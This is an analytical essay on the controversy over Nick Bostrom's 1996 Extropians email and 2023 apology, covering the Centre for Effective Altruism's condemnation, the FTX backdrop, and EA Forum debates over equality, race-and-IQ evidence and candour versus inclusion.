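# How effective altruist institutions and forum users responded to the Bostrom email

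## The 1996 email and the 2023 apology

In January 2023 Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher and professor at the University of Oxford, published an apology for a racist email he had sent to an internet mailing list in 1996. Within three days the story had reached the press, and people in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find and act on the ways of doing the most good, were arguing about it.

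Bostrom's ideas had shaped a large part of that movement. He introduced the term "existential risk", meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. His bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) warned of the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. According to his *CV*, he directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Oxford research centre he founded, from 2005 to 2024. The critical essay *The toxic ideology of longtermism* points out that many of the effective altruists who championed longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, had ties to FHI.

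The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs EA conferences, supports local groups and hosts the EA Forum, the movement's main public discussion site. Forum users vote on posts and comments, and the net result is called karma. Votes from users who have earned more karma count for more, and any user can cast a "strong" vote that counts for more than a normal one. Comments also have a separate agreement score, so a reader can upvote a comment as useful while disagreeing with it. Karma roughly indicates what active users approved of, but it is a poor substitute for a poll. It also doesn't measure how much discussion a post attracted. On the EA Forum's *Bostrom apology* page, which collects posts on the subject, a general discussion thread has 211 comments and 79 karma, while a personal response by Habiba Banu has 53 comments and 231 karma.

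### The email

The Extropians list was an unmoderated email forum of the 1990s where early transhumanists, people who hoped to use technology to overcome human limits, discussed science fiction and future technologies, among other topics. In August 1996 some members were debating whether giving offence helps to get ideas across. One of them, David Musick, had been criticised for writing a deliberately offensive post in an online discussion called BrainTennis. Musick (1996) answered on 21 August that he had meant to get people excited and then follow up with a few very nice posts. The next day, in *Offending People's Minds*, he distinguished insulting people from stating an idea bluntly. He thought insults make readers stop listening, while blunt statements provoke them into arguing back.

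Bostrom, then a 23-year-old graduate student in London, joined the discussion on 24 August. In *Re: Offending People's Minds* (1996), he wrote that he had always liked an "uncompromisingly objective" way of thinking and speaking, and that he found a logically correct statement more appealing the more repugnant it was. He gave the example "Blacks are more stupid than whites" and said that he liked the sentence and thought it was true.

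Bostrom then explained what he meant. From what he had read, he thought it probable that black people have a lower average IQ than mankind in general, and he thought that IQ correlates highly with what people normally mean by "smart" and "stupid". He said he might be wrong about the facts, and denied disliking black people or thinking it fair to treat them badly. But he wrote that most people would take the sentence as a declaration of hatred for black people, which he wrote out using a racial slur. He concluded that he and many others on the list would appreciate such bluntness and that it was laudable to accustom people to "the offensiveness of truth", but that anyone who tried it should be prepared for "some personal damage".

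Bostrom's practical advice in the email was therefore to be careful, and some of his later defenders described the email as an argument against giving needless offence. But his reasons all concerned the speaker, who would persuade few people and might suffer for trying. He did not consider what a black reader might feel. He also said that he believed the statement he used as his example.

Two members of the list quickly objected. Sarah Marr (1996) replied that "stupid" is a highly emotive word, that it was naive to expect anyone to interpret it objectively, and that such talk might damage Extropianism as a whole. She did not address the slur. Fred Moulton (1996) objected to Bostrom using the sentence as an example of a "truth" and suggested that people looking for offensive truths choose ones about themselves.

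Bostrom said in 2023 that he had apologised for the email within 24 hours, and what he wrote next in 1996 bears on that claim. Marr quoted two sentences from a reply that Bostrom sent a little under 24 hours after the email, according to its time stamp, though the clocks on the list were unreliable. He agreed that "stupid" was emotive, and proposed that the connotation might wear off if people used the word as if it had none. On 26 August, replying to a member who had written that one could pick precisely the word one wanted, Bostrom asked why anyone should insist on provocative terms when a dry technical vocabulary exists. He answered that "emotionally contaminated" words were taking the place of arguments in public debate, and that he would hate to pay tribute to this practice by giving up "the most expressive part of my language". The same day, in a message that Marr also quoted, he suggested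 that an educator might hope to teach many people the difference between his sentence about intelligence and the sentence of hatred. He was still arguing the point on 30 August. Eric Watt Forste (1996) quoted him asking whether a critic had mistaken a claim about black people for a claim about all black people. Forste replied that anyone who wanted to free such statements from their emotional associations would have to speak very carefully at all times, and doubted that the project was worth the trouble.

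Bostrom did not withdraw the claim about intelligence, the word "stupid" or the slur in any of these passages. He may still have made the early apology in the rest of the message that Marr quoted, elsewhere on the list or in private. But if he did, he is very unlikely to have taken back the sentence about intelligence, because he went on defending it for most of a week.

### The apology

Émile Torres, a former longtermist who had become a fierce critic of the view, found the email in a public web archive in 2022 while working on a series about longtermism and eugenics. Torres's Truthdig article, *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, recounts the discovery and what followed. Torres wrote to everyone in the thread to check that the email was genuine, and one of them confirmed it. Torres also contacted Anders Sandberg, a long-time collaborator of Bostrom's, who thought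 the email was probably authentic and, Torres infers, then alerted Bostrom. Torres says that the planned article would have given the email only a background role, and that Bostrom's attempt to get ahead of its publication drew more attention to the email than the article could have.

Bostrom began his *Apology for an Old Email*, dated 9 January 2023, by saying he had "caught wind" that somebody was searching the mailing list's archive for embarrassing material. He wrote that the list had contained occasional interesting ideas and much that was silly, mistaken or offensive, and that it would probably have been best for all of it to stay buried. He feared that others would pick out the worst passages, frame them maliciously and use them in "smear campaigns", so he was publishing the "worst of the worst" of his own contributions himself. He then reproduced the email with the slur uncensored.

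Bostrom then called the email disgusting, said that it "does not accurately represent my views, then or now", and called "the invocation of a racial slur" repulsive. He said that he had apologised within 24 hours of writing it and was apologising again "unreservedly". He rejected the slur but did not say whether he also rejected the statement about average IQ. The Daily Beast's *Top Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Admits Writing ‘Disgusting’ N-Word Mass Email* noted that he had not explicitly apologised for the IQ statement. The words "then or now" are also hard to reconcile with the messages of August 1996, unless he was referring only to the contempt that readers would find in the email.

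Under the question "What are my actual views?" Bostrom wrote that provocative styles of communication have a place, "but not like this". He called it deeply unfair that unequal access to education, nutrients and basic healthcare leads to unequal social outcomes, "including sometimes disparities in skills and cognitive capacity". He said he had given many thousands of pounds to charities working on this problem, among them GiveDirectly, the Black Health Alliance and the Iodine Global Network.

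He then asked whether genes contribute to differences between groups in cognitive abilities, and declined to answer. He wrote that the question was outside his expertise and of no particular interest to him, and that he would leave it to people with more relevant knowledge to debate whether genetic or epigenetic factors play any role "in addition to environmental factors". Vice summarised his view as a belief that disparities in cognitive capacity are due to unequal access to education, nutrition and healthcare. That goes further than he did, because he named those conditions as one cause and left open whether there were others.

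The longest passage of the apology concerns eugenics. *Philosophy don apologises for racist email*, an article in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, observed that the subject does not seem to come up in the email. Bostrom wrote that he did not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood" and recalled the atrocities committed in its name. He added that academic bioethicists sometimes use the word much more broadly, to include the genetic screening of embryos for parents undergoing IVF. In that broad sense he favoured some uses and opposed others, and he was "favorable to wide parental choice", including for some enhancements. He cited several of his own publications on the ethics of enhancement. He did not say why he had raised eugenics. His critics had a reason to raise it because his 2002 paper on existential risks had listed "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that people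 of lower intellectual ability would have more children and that humanity would become less intelligent over time. Both Torres and Vice quoted that paper when they wrote about the email.

Sandberg shared the apology on Twitter on 11 January. He wrote that the email did not represent the views or behaviour he had seen from Bostrom in 25 years of knowing him, and that it had become "significantly more offensive in the current cultural context". The 1996 thread gives him limited support. Marr answered the email without remarking on the slur, which suggests that it shocked some readers of that list less than it would shock readers now. But she and Moulton both thought the sentence about intelligence was a bad one to defend. Vice published Gault and Pearson's *Prominent AI Philosopher and ‘Father’ of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* (2023) on 12 January. By that evening CEA had condemned Bostrom's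 words in a short public statement.

### Four things that readers ran together

In the arguments that followed, people often did not distinguish between four acts: using or quoting a slur, asserting a gap in average test scores, asserting that the gap has a genetic cause, and saying that one does not know the cause.

Bostrom quoted the slur in a sentence that he expected other people to hear in his words, in order to say that he did not mean it. Philosophers call this mentioning a word, as opposed to using it. The distinction matters to what the email reveals about his feelings towards black people, but it does not settle whether he should have written the word out. He did not defend himself with this distinction in 2023.

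Bostrom did assert a gap in average scores. An anonymous commenter on the Forum post *Brief note on why EA should be careful to remain inclusive* argued that this had been the mainstream view among psychologists, citing *Intelligence: Knowns and Unknowns*, a 1996 report by a task force of the American Psychological Association. The task force wrote that African Americans had long averaged about 15 points below white Americans on IQ tests, though the difference might be shrinking, and that neither obvious bias in the tests nor socioeconomic status alone explained it. This supports a narrower claim than Bostrom's, because the task force compared two groups in one country, whereas he compared black people with mankind in general. His sentence about who is "stupid" also assumes that the tests measure what the word ordinarily means. Bostrom thought that they came close, while Torres calls the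 whole notion of IQ "highly dubious". Another user replied to the commenter that Bostrom not only thought the sentence true but had said that he liked it, and that its repugnance was part of the appeal.

The central claim of race science, which its supporters often call "human biodiversity" (HBD), is that racial differences in intelligence have a genetic cause. Torres writes that Bostrom expressed "exactly the view" that black people are less intelligent than whites for genetic reasons. Bostrom may have believed this, but his email gave no cause. The task force found little direct evidence for explanations based on caste and culture and none for a genetic one.

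In the apology, Bostrom said he did not know the cause, which on its face matches the task force's statement that no one knew. But the psychologists were reporting on a body of evidence, while Bostrom was apologising for a sentence he had once said he liked, to readers who wanted to hear whether he still believed it. Some thought he was a non-expert declining to judge a question outside his field. Others concluded that he still held his 1996 view and preferred not to say so.

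## The condemnation by the Centre for Effective Altruism and the effect of FTX

On 12 January 2023 Shakeel Hashim, CEA's head of communications, posted a four-sentence statement on the EA Forum that mentions neither Bostrom's apology nor his present views.

The Centre for Effective Altruism said that EA rests on "the core belief that all people count equally" and "unequivocally" condemned Bostrom's "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words". It rejected what it called "racist language" and a "callous discussion" of ideas that have hurt black people and still can, and said that both were "fundamentally inconsistent" with its mission of building an inclusive and welcoming community.

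The phrase "racist language" plainly refers to the slur. "Callous discussion" also covers the remarks about IQ, but CEA objected to their callousness and harm without saying whether the ideas were false. Kaspar Brandner thought CEA had accused Bostrom of racism, an accusation that can end a career, and called this borderline slanderous. Lukas Gloor, a Forum user who had defended the apology, replied that CEA was condemning Bostrom's language and manner rather than his beliefs. Gloor's reading fits the wording better, but someone who knew only the statement could easily have thought that Bostrom had written the words that week.

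CEA's statement did not mention that the email was 26 years old, that it came from a discussion about giving offence, or that Bostrom had apologised for it. The only link in the statement was to CEA's introductory essay on the principles of EA. Less than half an hour after the statement went up, another user posted a link to Bostrom's letter "for context", and the comment received 113 karma.

Readers also disagreed about which document CEA was condemning. The title refers to Bostrom's email, as a user called MaxRa noticed after first asking for clarification. But by then people were calling both the email and the apology racist, and "words" could mean either. Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind LessWrong, a discussion site of the closely related rationalist community, suspected from the wording that CEA had been vague on purpose, because condemning the apology would anger the many EAs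 who found it reasonable and openly excluding it would anger the public. BrownHairedEevee, a user with the opposite politics, wanted CEA to take a firm stand against race science and withdrew a strong upvote because of the same vagueness. Hashim later said that CEA had meant the email, which fits the title, and that it had not occurred to him that anyone could be unsure.

### Do all people count equally?

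Habryka's long comment of 13 January under the Centre for Effective Altruism post was the most prominent attack on the statement. He wrote that counting people equally was not a core belief of EA and that he could not remember anyone seriously arguing for it in almost ten years. He pointed to the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a unit health economists use to count years of life, with years in poor health counting for less. He said most ways of using QALYs value young people more than old people. EAs also discuss whether some beings could matter more because they can feel more happiness or suffering, and whether artificial minds could matter morally at all.

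Habryka did think that people should count about equally in practice, because he believed human minds differ little in morally relevant ways and did not expect the small differences to line up with racist ideas. But that conclusion depends on empirical findings, and different findings could in principle overturn it. He therefore thought CEA was offering a reassurance it could not honestly give.

Amber Dawn, another Forum user, replied that she did see equal counting as foundational, and that it means one person's wellbeing matters no more than another's. She gave the example of a British nationalist who rejects this principle and would choose a small benefit for Britons over a large one for foreigners.

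Counting QALYs can favour the young without violating equality in Amber Dawn's sense. Suppose a hospital can save either a 20-year-old, who would live another 60 years, or an 80-year-old, who would live another eight, all in good health. Counting QALYs favours the younger patient by 60 to eight, but each year of the older patient's life counts in full. He loses because he has fewer years to gain, just as a donor may prefer a poor recipient to a rich one because the poor person will gain more from the money. The hospital would violate equality if it counted each of his years as half a year because he was old, foreign or black.

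This answers Habryka on age but not on beings who can feel more than others, a case Amber Dawn admitted was trickier. On that case, Habryka imagined that humanity's evolutionary ancestors were still alive. Most people give an ape less moral weight than a human, and there is no sharp boundary between the two, so he thought moral weight must change gradually with genetic differences. He thought it would then be surprising if living humans did not differ in moral weight at all. Vidur Kapur replied with the view of classical utilitarians, who judge actions by the pleasure and suffering they produce. They count a unit of pleasure the same whoever feels it, including a fish, even if the world's fish then matter more in total than its people. Habryka thought that conclusion was very far from a consensus in EA.

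The two sides were mostly talking about different quantities, and both could be right. Amber Dawn and Kapur meant that equal amounts of wellbeing get equal weight, while Habryka meant that nothing guarantees that everyone has the same capacity for wellbeing. Devin Kalish made a similar point by asking in what respect people are supposed to be equal. A beggar and a billionaire who each receive a hundred dollars get the same amount of money but do not benefit equally from it. Kalish traced equal consideration of interests to the philosophers Jeremy Bentham, Henry Sidgwick and Peter Singer, called it a cornerstone of EA, and thought race was the easiest case for applying it. An IQ score does not measure how much a person can suffer, so a gap in average scores gives no reason to discount anyone's suffering.

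CEA's essay also supports the modest reading. David Mears quoted the relevant paragraph, which allows special concern for family and friends and requires equal weight only "when trying to do as much good as possible". Hashim confirmed that CEA had meant what Amber Dawn described. CEA edited the essay to say so, and to present its principles as "core hypotheses, but subject to revision".

Habryka also asked why CEA had raised the principle at all. Bostrom had not said that black people's wellbeing matters less, and a person can give everyone's wellbeing equal weight while believing that one race is less intelligent than another. A user called britomart, who welcomed the statement, made a similar point. Someone had asked how a movement that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on helping people, mostly in Africa, could have a problem with racism. She answered that racism also includes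 thinking some races inferior, and that people who think so may still send aid. Hashim said CEA included the line because many people might conclude from the email that EA was racist. He apologised for the implication that Bostrom disagreed with the principle, and called the drafting "sloppy".

### Why CEA spoke, and for whom

Habryka also denied that CEA could speak for the EA community, or even for its own staff. He argued that organisations do not have beliefs, and that when they pretend to, it is usually so that no individual has to take responsibility. He asked Hashim to speak as himself. He was confident that many CEA employees felt badly represented, though he named none. The objection is strongest against the statement's opening line, where CEA said what a whole movement believes. It is weaker against the rest, because an organisation that runs conferences can surely say what conduct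 it does not want at them.

Leaving the matter to individuals was also difficult in practice because, according to a commenter called DevUlf, CEA's media policy stopped employees from commenting on controversial issues without permission from its leaders, including Hashim. Hashim did not respond to this in the thread.

Some users preferred a personal statement for its tone. Banu (2023), in *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"*, was at least as severe as CEA. But she linked to Bostrom's letter, judged the email and the apology separately, and explained why the history of eugenics, including some 60,000 sterilisations under American programmes, made her mistrust him. The user Cinera largely disagreed with her, yet strongly upvoted her post and strongly downvoted CEA's, because hers read as an honest account of what she thought. Chris Leong complained that CEA had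 addressed its own community in "perfect PR speak", and said he would have been content with no message at all.

Others wanted CEA to stay silent. Peter Berggren considered the matter personal and unconnected to CEA's programmes. Britomart replied that she was a relative outsider who gave to GiveDirectly, that Bostrom's explanation had put her off, and that she would have taken silence from EA institutions as tacit approval. Her comment received 92 karma, compared with 52 for Berggren's. Jason, a regular commenter, added that people draw such conclusions whether or not they should, and that the damage to a movement's reputation is the same either way. He did not think CEA needed to tell EAs anything about Bostrom, since they could read the letter themselves, and he thought the statement was meant for outsiders. But he wondered how a statement not much longer than a tweet fitted with CEA's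 "fidelity model", its warning that EA ideas are hard to convey in brief messages.

Gloor first thought a statement was unnecessary because disagreeing with the email seemed obvious. He changed his mind when he saw a few people argue that the original email was more or less fine. Answering them seems to me a better reason for CEA to speak than fear of bad publicity, and it would have justified a statement that gave the date and mentioned the apology.

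On 20 January Hashim explained that CEA had drafted the statement as a short quotation for journalists who asked for comment. He now thought that posting it on the Forum had been a mistake and the wrong way to address EAs. He was still glad that CEA had said something, because members needed to hear that it cared about inclusion, and many had told him they were glad too. He wished he had written with more precision and nuance, and he agreed with critics that CEA and others in EA worried too much about public relations.

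His account explains most of what was missing. A reporter who quotes a condemnation supplies the date and background in the surrounding article. In 2024, for example, the news report *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher* dated the email to the 1990s before quoting CEA's line about "reprehensible words". On the Forum, the same sentences appeared without that context. Hashim conceded that a link to the email would have helped, but he did not respond to the complaint that CEA had ignored Bostrom's apology.

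### The shadow of FTX

Two months earlier, EA had gone through a much larger crisis, the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Sam Bankman-Fried, a billionaire and one of the movement's best-known supporters, co-founded FTX in 2019, and the FTX Foundation became a major funder of EA projects. According to the Forum's topic page *FTX collapse*, the exchange failed after it emerged that Alameda, a trading firm Bankman-Fried had also co-founded, held much of its wealth in a token that FTX issued. FTX owed $9 billion and had less than $1 billion in liquid assets. Bankman-Fried was later convicted of fraud. Critics accused EA leaders of having ignored warnings about him. When the email surfaced, Vice mentioned Bankman-Fried's longtermist beliefs in its story about Bostrom.

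Several Forum users inferred from the timing that FTX explained CEA's haste. One asked for "a moment of sympathy" for its staff, who had faced harsh criticism weeks earlier for failing to make a quick, conventional statement about FTX and now faced criticism for making one about Bostrom. Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist and frequent commenter, called the statement reactive and panicked. Hashim did not mention FTX when he explained the statement. He said CEA had written it for journalists, and since Vice published its story on the same day, the press alone could explain the speed. CEA's experience with FTX in November may have made it more ready to speak, but no one from CEA said so in the thread.

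Another user objected that the comparison misdescribed what people had wanted after FTX. The user said that EAs had condemned Bankman-Fried almost unanimously within days, whereas many thought Bostrom's apology was reasonable, and that CEA had helped to establish Alameda and FTX and then promoted them, while its formal ties to Bostrom were much looser. Critics had therefore wanted CEA to examine its own part in the affair, accept responsibility where it was due, and show that it had learned something, which the user thought it still had not done. The user slightly overstated the difference in ties, because CEA shared a building with FHI and often worked with it, but CEA still could not answer a demand for self-examination by quickly condemning someone else. One anonymous commenter told CEA to publish the details of its early involvement with Alameda before it tried to "cancel" other people.

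Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* provides better evidence that many EAs already distrusted their leaders. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within the movement, and CEA surveyed EAs in December 2022. Around half of respondents said FTX had given them concerns about the leaders of EA "meta" organisations, those that, like CEA, support the movement as a whole. Similar shares had concerns about the organisations themselves and about the community and its norms. More than 30% had substantially lost trust in EA public figures or leadership. However, majorities still trusted EA organisations, satisfaction with the community had fallen only slightly, and respondents tended to agree that the community had responded well to the crisis.

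Rethink Priorities collected these answers before the email became public, so they indicate Forum users' mood when CEA made its statement, but not whether that mood caused anyone's reaction to it. The sample may also be skewed, since a Rethink Priorities employee acknowledged that anger about FTX could have led some people to take the survey. The employee also acknowledged that the survey's design made it hard to establish causes.

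A follow-up survey a year later does not separate the effects of the two affairs either. In *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*, Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers (2024) of Rethink Priorities reported that average satisfaction fell from 6.99 out of 10 at the end of 2022 to 6.77 in December 2023 and January 2024. They also found slightly less trust in CEA and in Open Philanthropy, the largest EA funder, and 41% of respondents at least somewhat agreed that EA had a vacuum of leadership. The argument over Bostrom took place between the two surveys, but so did everything else that happened to EA in 2023, including Bankman-Fried's trial.

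Distrust could lead people to opposite conclusions. A user called Sabs complained that after FTX some EAs had leaked screenshots of private discussions to reporters, and that CEA was now "publicly knifing" a colleague and founding figure. Sabs thought that nobody could rely on people who turned on one another so readily, and that CEA should have said nothing, at least for the moment. The leaks are a poor parallel, since Torres, an outside critic, found the email in a public archive. Jason replied that trust does not require silence about a leader's bad behaviour, and that leaders should expect more scrutiny than other people. He thought a movement that protected its founders would be less trustworthy. Both could appeal to the lessons of FTX, which is a reason to doubt that FTX alone decided which side anyone took.

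Some users said they were tired of scandal. One anonymous commenter summed up the previous year of EA as useful work on poverty and animal welfare, accompanied by longtermists announcing racist emails and stolen billions. The commenter admitted this was uncharitable but felt that some longtermists were dragging down the rest of the movement. Under Rohit Krishnan's post *Do better, please* (2023), a self-described utilitarian wrote that the Forum's response to Bostrom had shaken their belief in EA's ability to do good "much more than the FTX scandal did". They no longer felt able to recommend EA, in case people visited the Forum and wondered whether they were racist.

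Kalish went further and used this weariness to explain the votes. He could not believe that so many people had honestly misread an ordinary statement about equality, and suspected that they upvoted Habryka because "this much scandal in a row hurts" and they wanted to defend a favourite. But he was guessing at strangers' motives, and voters might have agreed with any of the several reasons Habryka gave that had nothing to do with protecting Bostrom, including the missing link and the claim to speak for everyone. Amber Dawn's reply to Habryka also ended with more karma than his own comment, 187 to 177, which is hard to explain if most voters were trying to protect Bostrom.

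### Others in the field

People at other organisations were more willing to criticise the apology. Peter Wildeford, the co-chief executive of Rethink Priorities, posted his criticism in a personal capacity, much as Habryka had asked Hashim to do. The acting director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, tweeted that the apology should have been "a clear and unequivocal disavowal of 'race science'" and said they were "profoundly disappointed that it was not". The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank in the same field, issued its own statement on race and intelligence.

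These critics asked more of Bostrom than CEA had. By Hashim's account, CEA was condemning an email that Bostrom had already called disgusting, so he could have agreed with nearly all of the condemnation. Chana Messinger made this point in the thread, adding that it can still be rough to hear others agree with your self-criticism. The Cambridge director objected to what Bostrom had written that week and to his decision to leave the question of genetic causes open, so another apology for the 1996 email would not have answered the objection.

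Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and is one of the main funders of Open Philanthropy with Cari Tuna, commented on Twitter on the posts by Krishnan and Banu. Open Philanthropy had given FHI more money than any other donor. Moskovitz was concerned with how people discuss race and intelligence. He wrote that extraordinary and dangerous claims need almost unassailable evidence, and that people who make them without it quickly lose credibility and trust. He thought that even discussing the relevant facts becomes dangerous if one person who already holds racist beliefs acts on them.

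## What forum users disagreed about

Almost everyone who posted on the EA Forum agreed that Bostrom should not have written the 1996 email, but they disagreed about whether he had apologised for it properly. The argument soon widened to include what a community should do when honest speech makes some of its members feel unwelcome.

### Was the apology adequate?

Habiba Banu, who then went by Habiba Islam, thought Bostrom's apology was mostly self-defence. In *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"*, she called it cowardly of him to dwell on the email's age, on what other people had written on the list and on his fear of smears. She did not want to ban the subject of race and intelligence, and she thought people could sometimes be plainly wrong online. But she objected to anyone discussing the subject as though it had no history, since eugenicists had once passed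 off false claims about race as science. She argued that ignoring that record, or setting empathy aside, is a failure of reasoning as well as manners, because it creates a blind spot and probably leads to the wrong answer.

Some defenders asked what in the apology was false. In *Does EA understand how to apologize for things?*, titotal (2023) replied that accuracy is the wrong test, and that a sincere apology acknowledges the offence, explains it, expresses remorse and offers to make amends. For comparison, titotal imagined insulting someone's mother about her weight, then apologising for the language while insisting that her body mass index really is well above average. By titotal's count, Bostrom spent one of his nine paragraphs apologising and five on his current views about race, intelligence, genetics and eugenics. The original email had mentioned neither genes nor eugenics, so titotal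 also blamed him for the debate about race science that then filled the Forum.

One commenter defended the passage on eugenics, arguing that critics were bound to accuse Bostrom of supporting it. The user titotal replied that Bostrom had tried to write an apology and a defence in one document and had failed at both. In titotal's view, Bostrom should have answered the people he had hurt first and dealt with Twitter later, and he could have done so without lying about his views.

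The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, was criticized that same week for approving and then withdrawing a grant connected with a far-right Swedish newspaper. titotal thought FLI's first statement was even worse than Bostrom's because it did not admit a mistake. Several critics became less critical after FLI added that it found neo-Nazi groups "despicable" and regretted not rejecting the proposal sooner. A clear statement about race and IQ might have won over some of Bostrom's critics too. But FLI could condemn Nazism without misstating its beliefs, whereas Bostrom would have had to say that genes play no part in the racial IQ gap, which he may not have believed.

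In *Do better, please*, Rohit Krishnan argued that nobody would trust a person who believes in racial differences in intelligence to make fair decisions about resources or humanity's long-term future. He sketched a better apology, in which Bostrom would have called himself an idiot, said that IQ gaps between races persist but are closing, and urged more work to close them. A commenter said Krishnan contradicted himself by condemning belief in a gap and then affirming one. The two passages are consistent if he was condemning belief in inborn differences and affirming only a gap in average scores.

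Thorstad, a philosophy professor who criticises effective altruism on his blog and later wrote a series there on "human biodiversity", went further in a post of 12 January 2023. He wrote that Bostrom's claim about average IQ came out of a long history of racist pseudoscience and "must be rejected". He also denied that the email was an isolated incident, since other Extropians had been involved in racist and sexist episodes that he thought Bostrom must have known about. His rejection of the IQ claim is too sweeping for the American gap in average scores, which the 1996 task force had accepted. It is stronger against Bostrom's comparison with all of mankind because, as Banu noted, the international IQ databases are a poor basis for conclusions.

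Cinera, a black student who had moved from Nigeria to Britain the year before and was training to work on AI safety, wrote a post first titled *I support Bostrom* and later renamed. Cinera felt "very relieved" that Bostrom had not pretended to hold more acceptable views, and thought that people who plan for the whole of humanity have a special duty to report their beliefs accurately, even when society punishes them for it. Cinera called the email distasteful, saw little use in judging Bostrom by what he had written as a student, and deliberately left the question of race and IQ out of the post.

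Another black commenter answered that nobody would praise the integrity of a Holocaust denier, and that most black people they had talked to were deeply hurt by the apology. Cinera agreed that the post gave only Cinera's own view. The comparison shows that being honest about a belief doesn't excuse holding it, but it fits Bostrom badly because he took no position on the role of genes in 2023. That also weakens Cinera's praise, because declining to answer is not obviously candid. One reader who cared about intellectual honesty as much as Cinera did found the apology theatrical and respected Bostrom's integrity less after reading it.

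Other defenders thought the offence was ordinary. A user called Ofer guessed that almost everyone has done something at least as bad. Ofer calculated that if the chance of doing something that bad in any given hour equals the chance of tossing 15 heads in a row, only about 0.02% of people would avoid it for 278,860 hours, roughly the length of Bostrom's adult life. The arithmetic is correct, but the calculation assumes that people do something as bad as the email about once every four years, so it cannot persuade anyone who doubts that. Amber Dawn did doubt it, and said the apology bothered her more because she could not tell why Bostrom had written the email or how his opinions had since changed.

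Another defender said that people should be free to say "I don't know what's true" where the truth is unclear, though not about something like the Holocaust. That argument depended on how unclear the truth was in this case. Some users cited a survey of intelligence researchers in which far more respondents attributed racial gaps to both genes and environment than to environment alone. Another user, Muireall, pointed out that only 265 of the 1,345 experts approached had replied and that only 86 had answered the question about the United States. That is about 6% of those approached, and researchers with strong views may have been more likely to answer, so the survey is weak evidence of what researchers in the field think.

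Genetics provides more direct evidence. The biologist Kevin Bird looked for signs that natural selection had pushed the relevant genetic variants in different directions in African and European populations, and found none (*No support for the hereditarian hypothesis of the Black–White achievement gap using polygenic scores and tests for divergent selection*, 2021). The fact that genes affect differences within groups also doesn't show that there is a genetic gap between them. Seeds from one packet will grow to different heights in the same pot for genetic reasons, but if the plants in a second pot are taller on average, better soil may be the whole explanation. A non-expert could therefore say honestly in 2023 that he did not know what caused the gap, and that nobody had found good evidence for a genetic cause.

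One user was glad that Bostrom had not bent his views under pressure but thought his apology left too much unexplained. The user asked EAs to imagine a visitor who gives them surveys and IQ tests, then announces that EA is harmful, racist, ugly and stupid, adding that he likes the sentence and thinks it is true. Even if the visitor's numbers were right, the user would not want him looking after anyone's interests. Bostrom had never said why he once enjoyed such a sentence or how he came to repudiate it. This seems the fairest criticism of the apology, since he could have answered it without taking any position on genetics.

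### When candour and inclusion conflict

Many of these disagreements involved decoupling, several users' term for judging whether a claim is true separately from its associations, its history and the effects of saying it. A reader who decouples would check Bostrom's sentence about intelligence against test scores, while other readers would ask why anyone would like such a sentence, who has used it before and how a black colleague would feel reading it. People who decouple often consider this the more rational way to read. Banu's argument challenges that view, because the history of a claim can be evidence about how far to trust the people making it.

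Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thought the split followed social divisions within the movement. He said "normie" EAs saw glaring problems in Bostrom's statement and wanted the community to learn from it, while "rationalist" EAs wanted to debate race and IQ or thought the affair too minor to discuss. He blamed a huge part of EA's bad reputation and internal strife on its overlap with the rationalist community.

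Brundage's evidence for a large divide included the near silence on LessWrong, which he first attributed to censorship. A user replied that LessWrong had not banned the topic and that its readers found it unfruitful. The user thought rationalists had no special interest in debating race but were more likely than other people to object when someone forbade it. Brundage withdrew the word "censorship" but still thought the divide was large. The silence fits the user's account better than the idea that rationalists were eager for the debate.

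Opinions also varied within camps. A trans woman who had spent more than a decade among rationalists wrote that she had believed in "human biodiversity" in 2015 and 2016, and that promoting it was one of the biggest regrets of her life. She described a close friend who had started with a claim about averages and come to think that an intellectually demanding organisation must be discriminating against white and Asian people unless black people were heavily under-represented in it. She said she had seen many other kind and reasonable friends move to the far right in the same way.

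The psychologist Geoffrey Miller saw the dispute as a conflict between psychological types. He said he had Asperger's, and that EA had long been a refuge for people like him, who reason well about systems but sometimes give offence because they cannot "read the room". He argued that adopting what he called "woke cancel culture norms" would drive them away. Another user had begun to feel that EA was thanking such people for pointing out moral horrors and world-ending risks, but now wanted them to leave.

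An autistic commenter told Miller that open debate about race and IQ made him feel sick and anxious rather than welcome, and worried that he was associating with bad people. He accepted that autism and decoupling were probably connected, but noted that Bostrom had known he was breaking a taboo. The email's warning about "personal damage" supports this. Another user, AnonymousQualy, also asked for patience with people who break norms by accident while trying to do good, but said that neither condition applied here. Miller answered that taboos vary between cultures, and that his students at a Chinese university had wanted to discuss race and intelligence much more than he did. AnonymousQualy agreed about leniency across cultures but did not think it was relevant to Bostrom's letter.

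Appealing to consequences did not settle the disagreement. One utilitarian wrote that people on the Forum should by default put social welfare first, and that defending a breach of such a strong taboo hurt EA's credibility. A critic replied that anyone who asks for this should admit to giving up some honesty, and that an EA movement in 1950 that deferred to taboos would have kept quiet about segregation. The user Aptdell suggested treating claims about racial differences as information hazards, meaning information that does harm when it spreads, even if it is true. This reasoning is weaker for claims about race than for instructions on how to make a dangerous virus, where most people accept it. Such instructions are hard to find, while the claims about race were already public, so silence on the Forum would have protected people much less. Even a real information hazard is only a reason to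 say nothing, and could not have justified asking Bostrom to deny something he believed.

### What the votes can show

Cinera wrote in Bostrom's defence because critics seemed to dominate the Forum. A reader of *I support Bostrom* was surprised, because most of the highly upvoted comments seemed to favour the apology. Both had some evidence. Banu's post was the top one on the subject, but on the morning of 13 January two comments calling the apology reasonable had 65 karma each, among the highest in their discussion. One user suspected that people who liked the apology were keeping quiet because praising it risked their reputations more than attacking it did. If so, there were fewer critics than the comments suggested.

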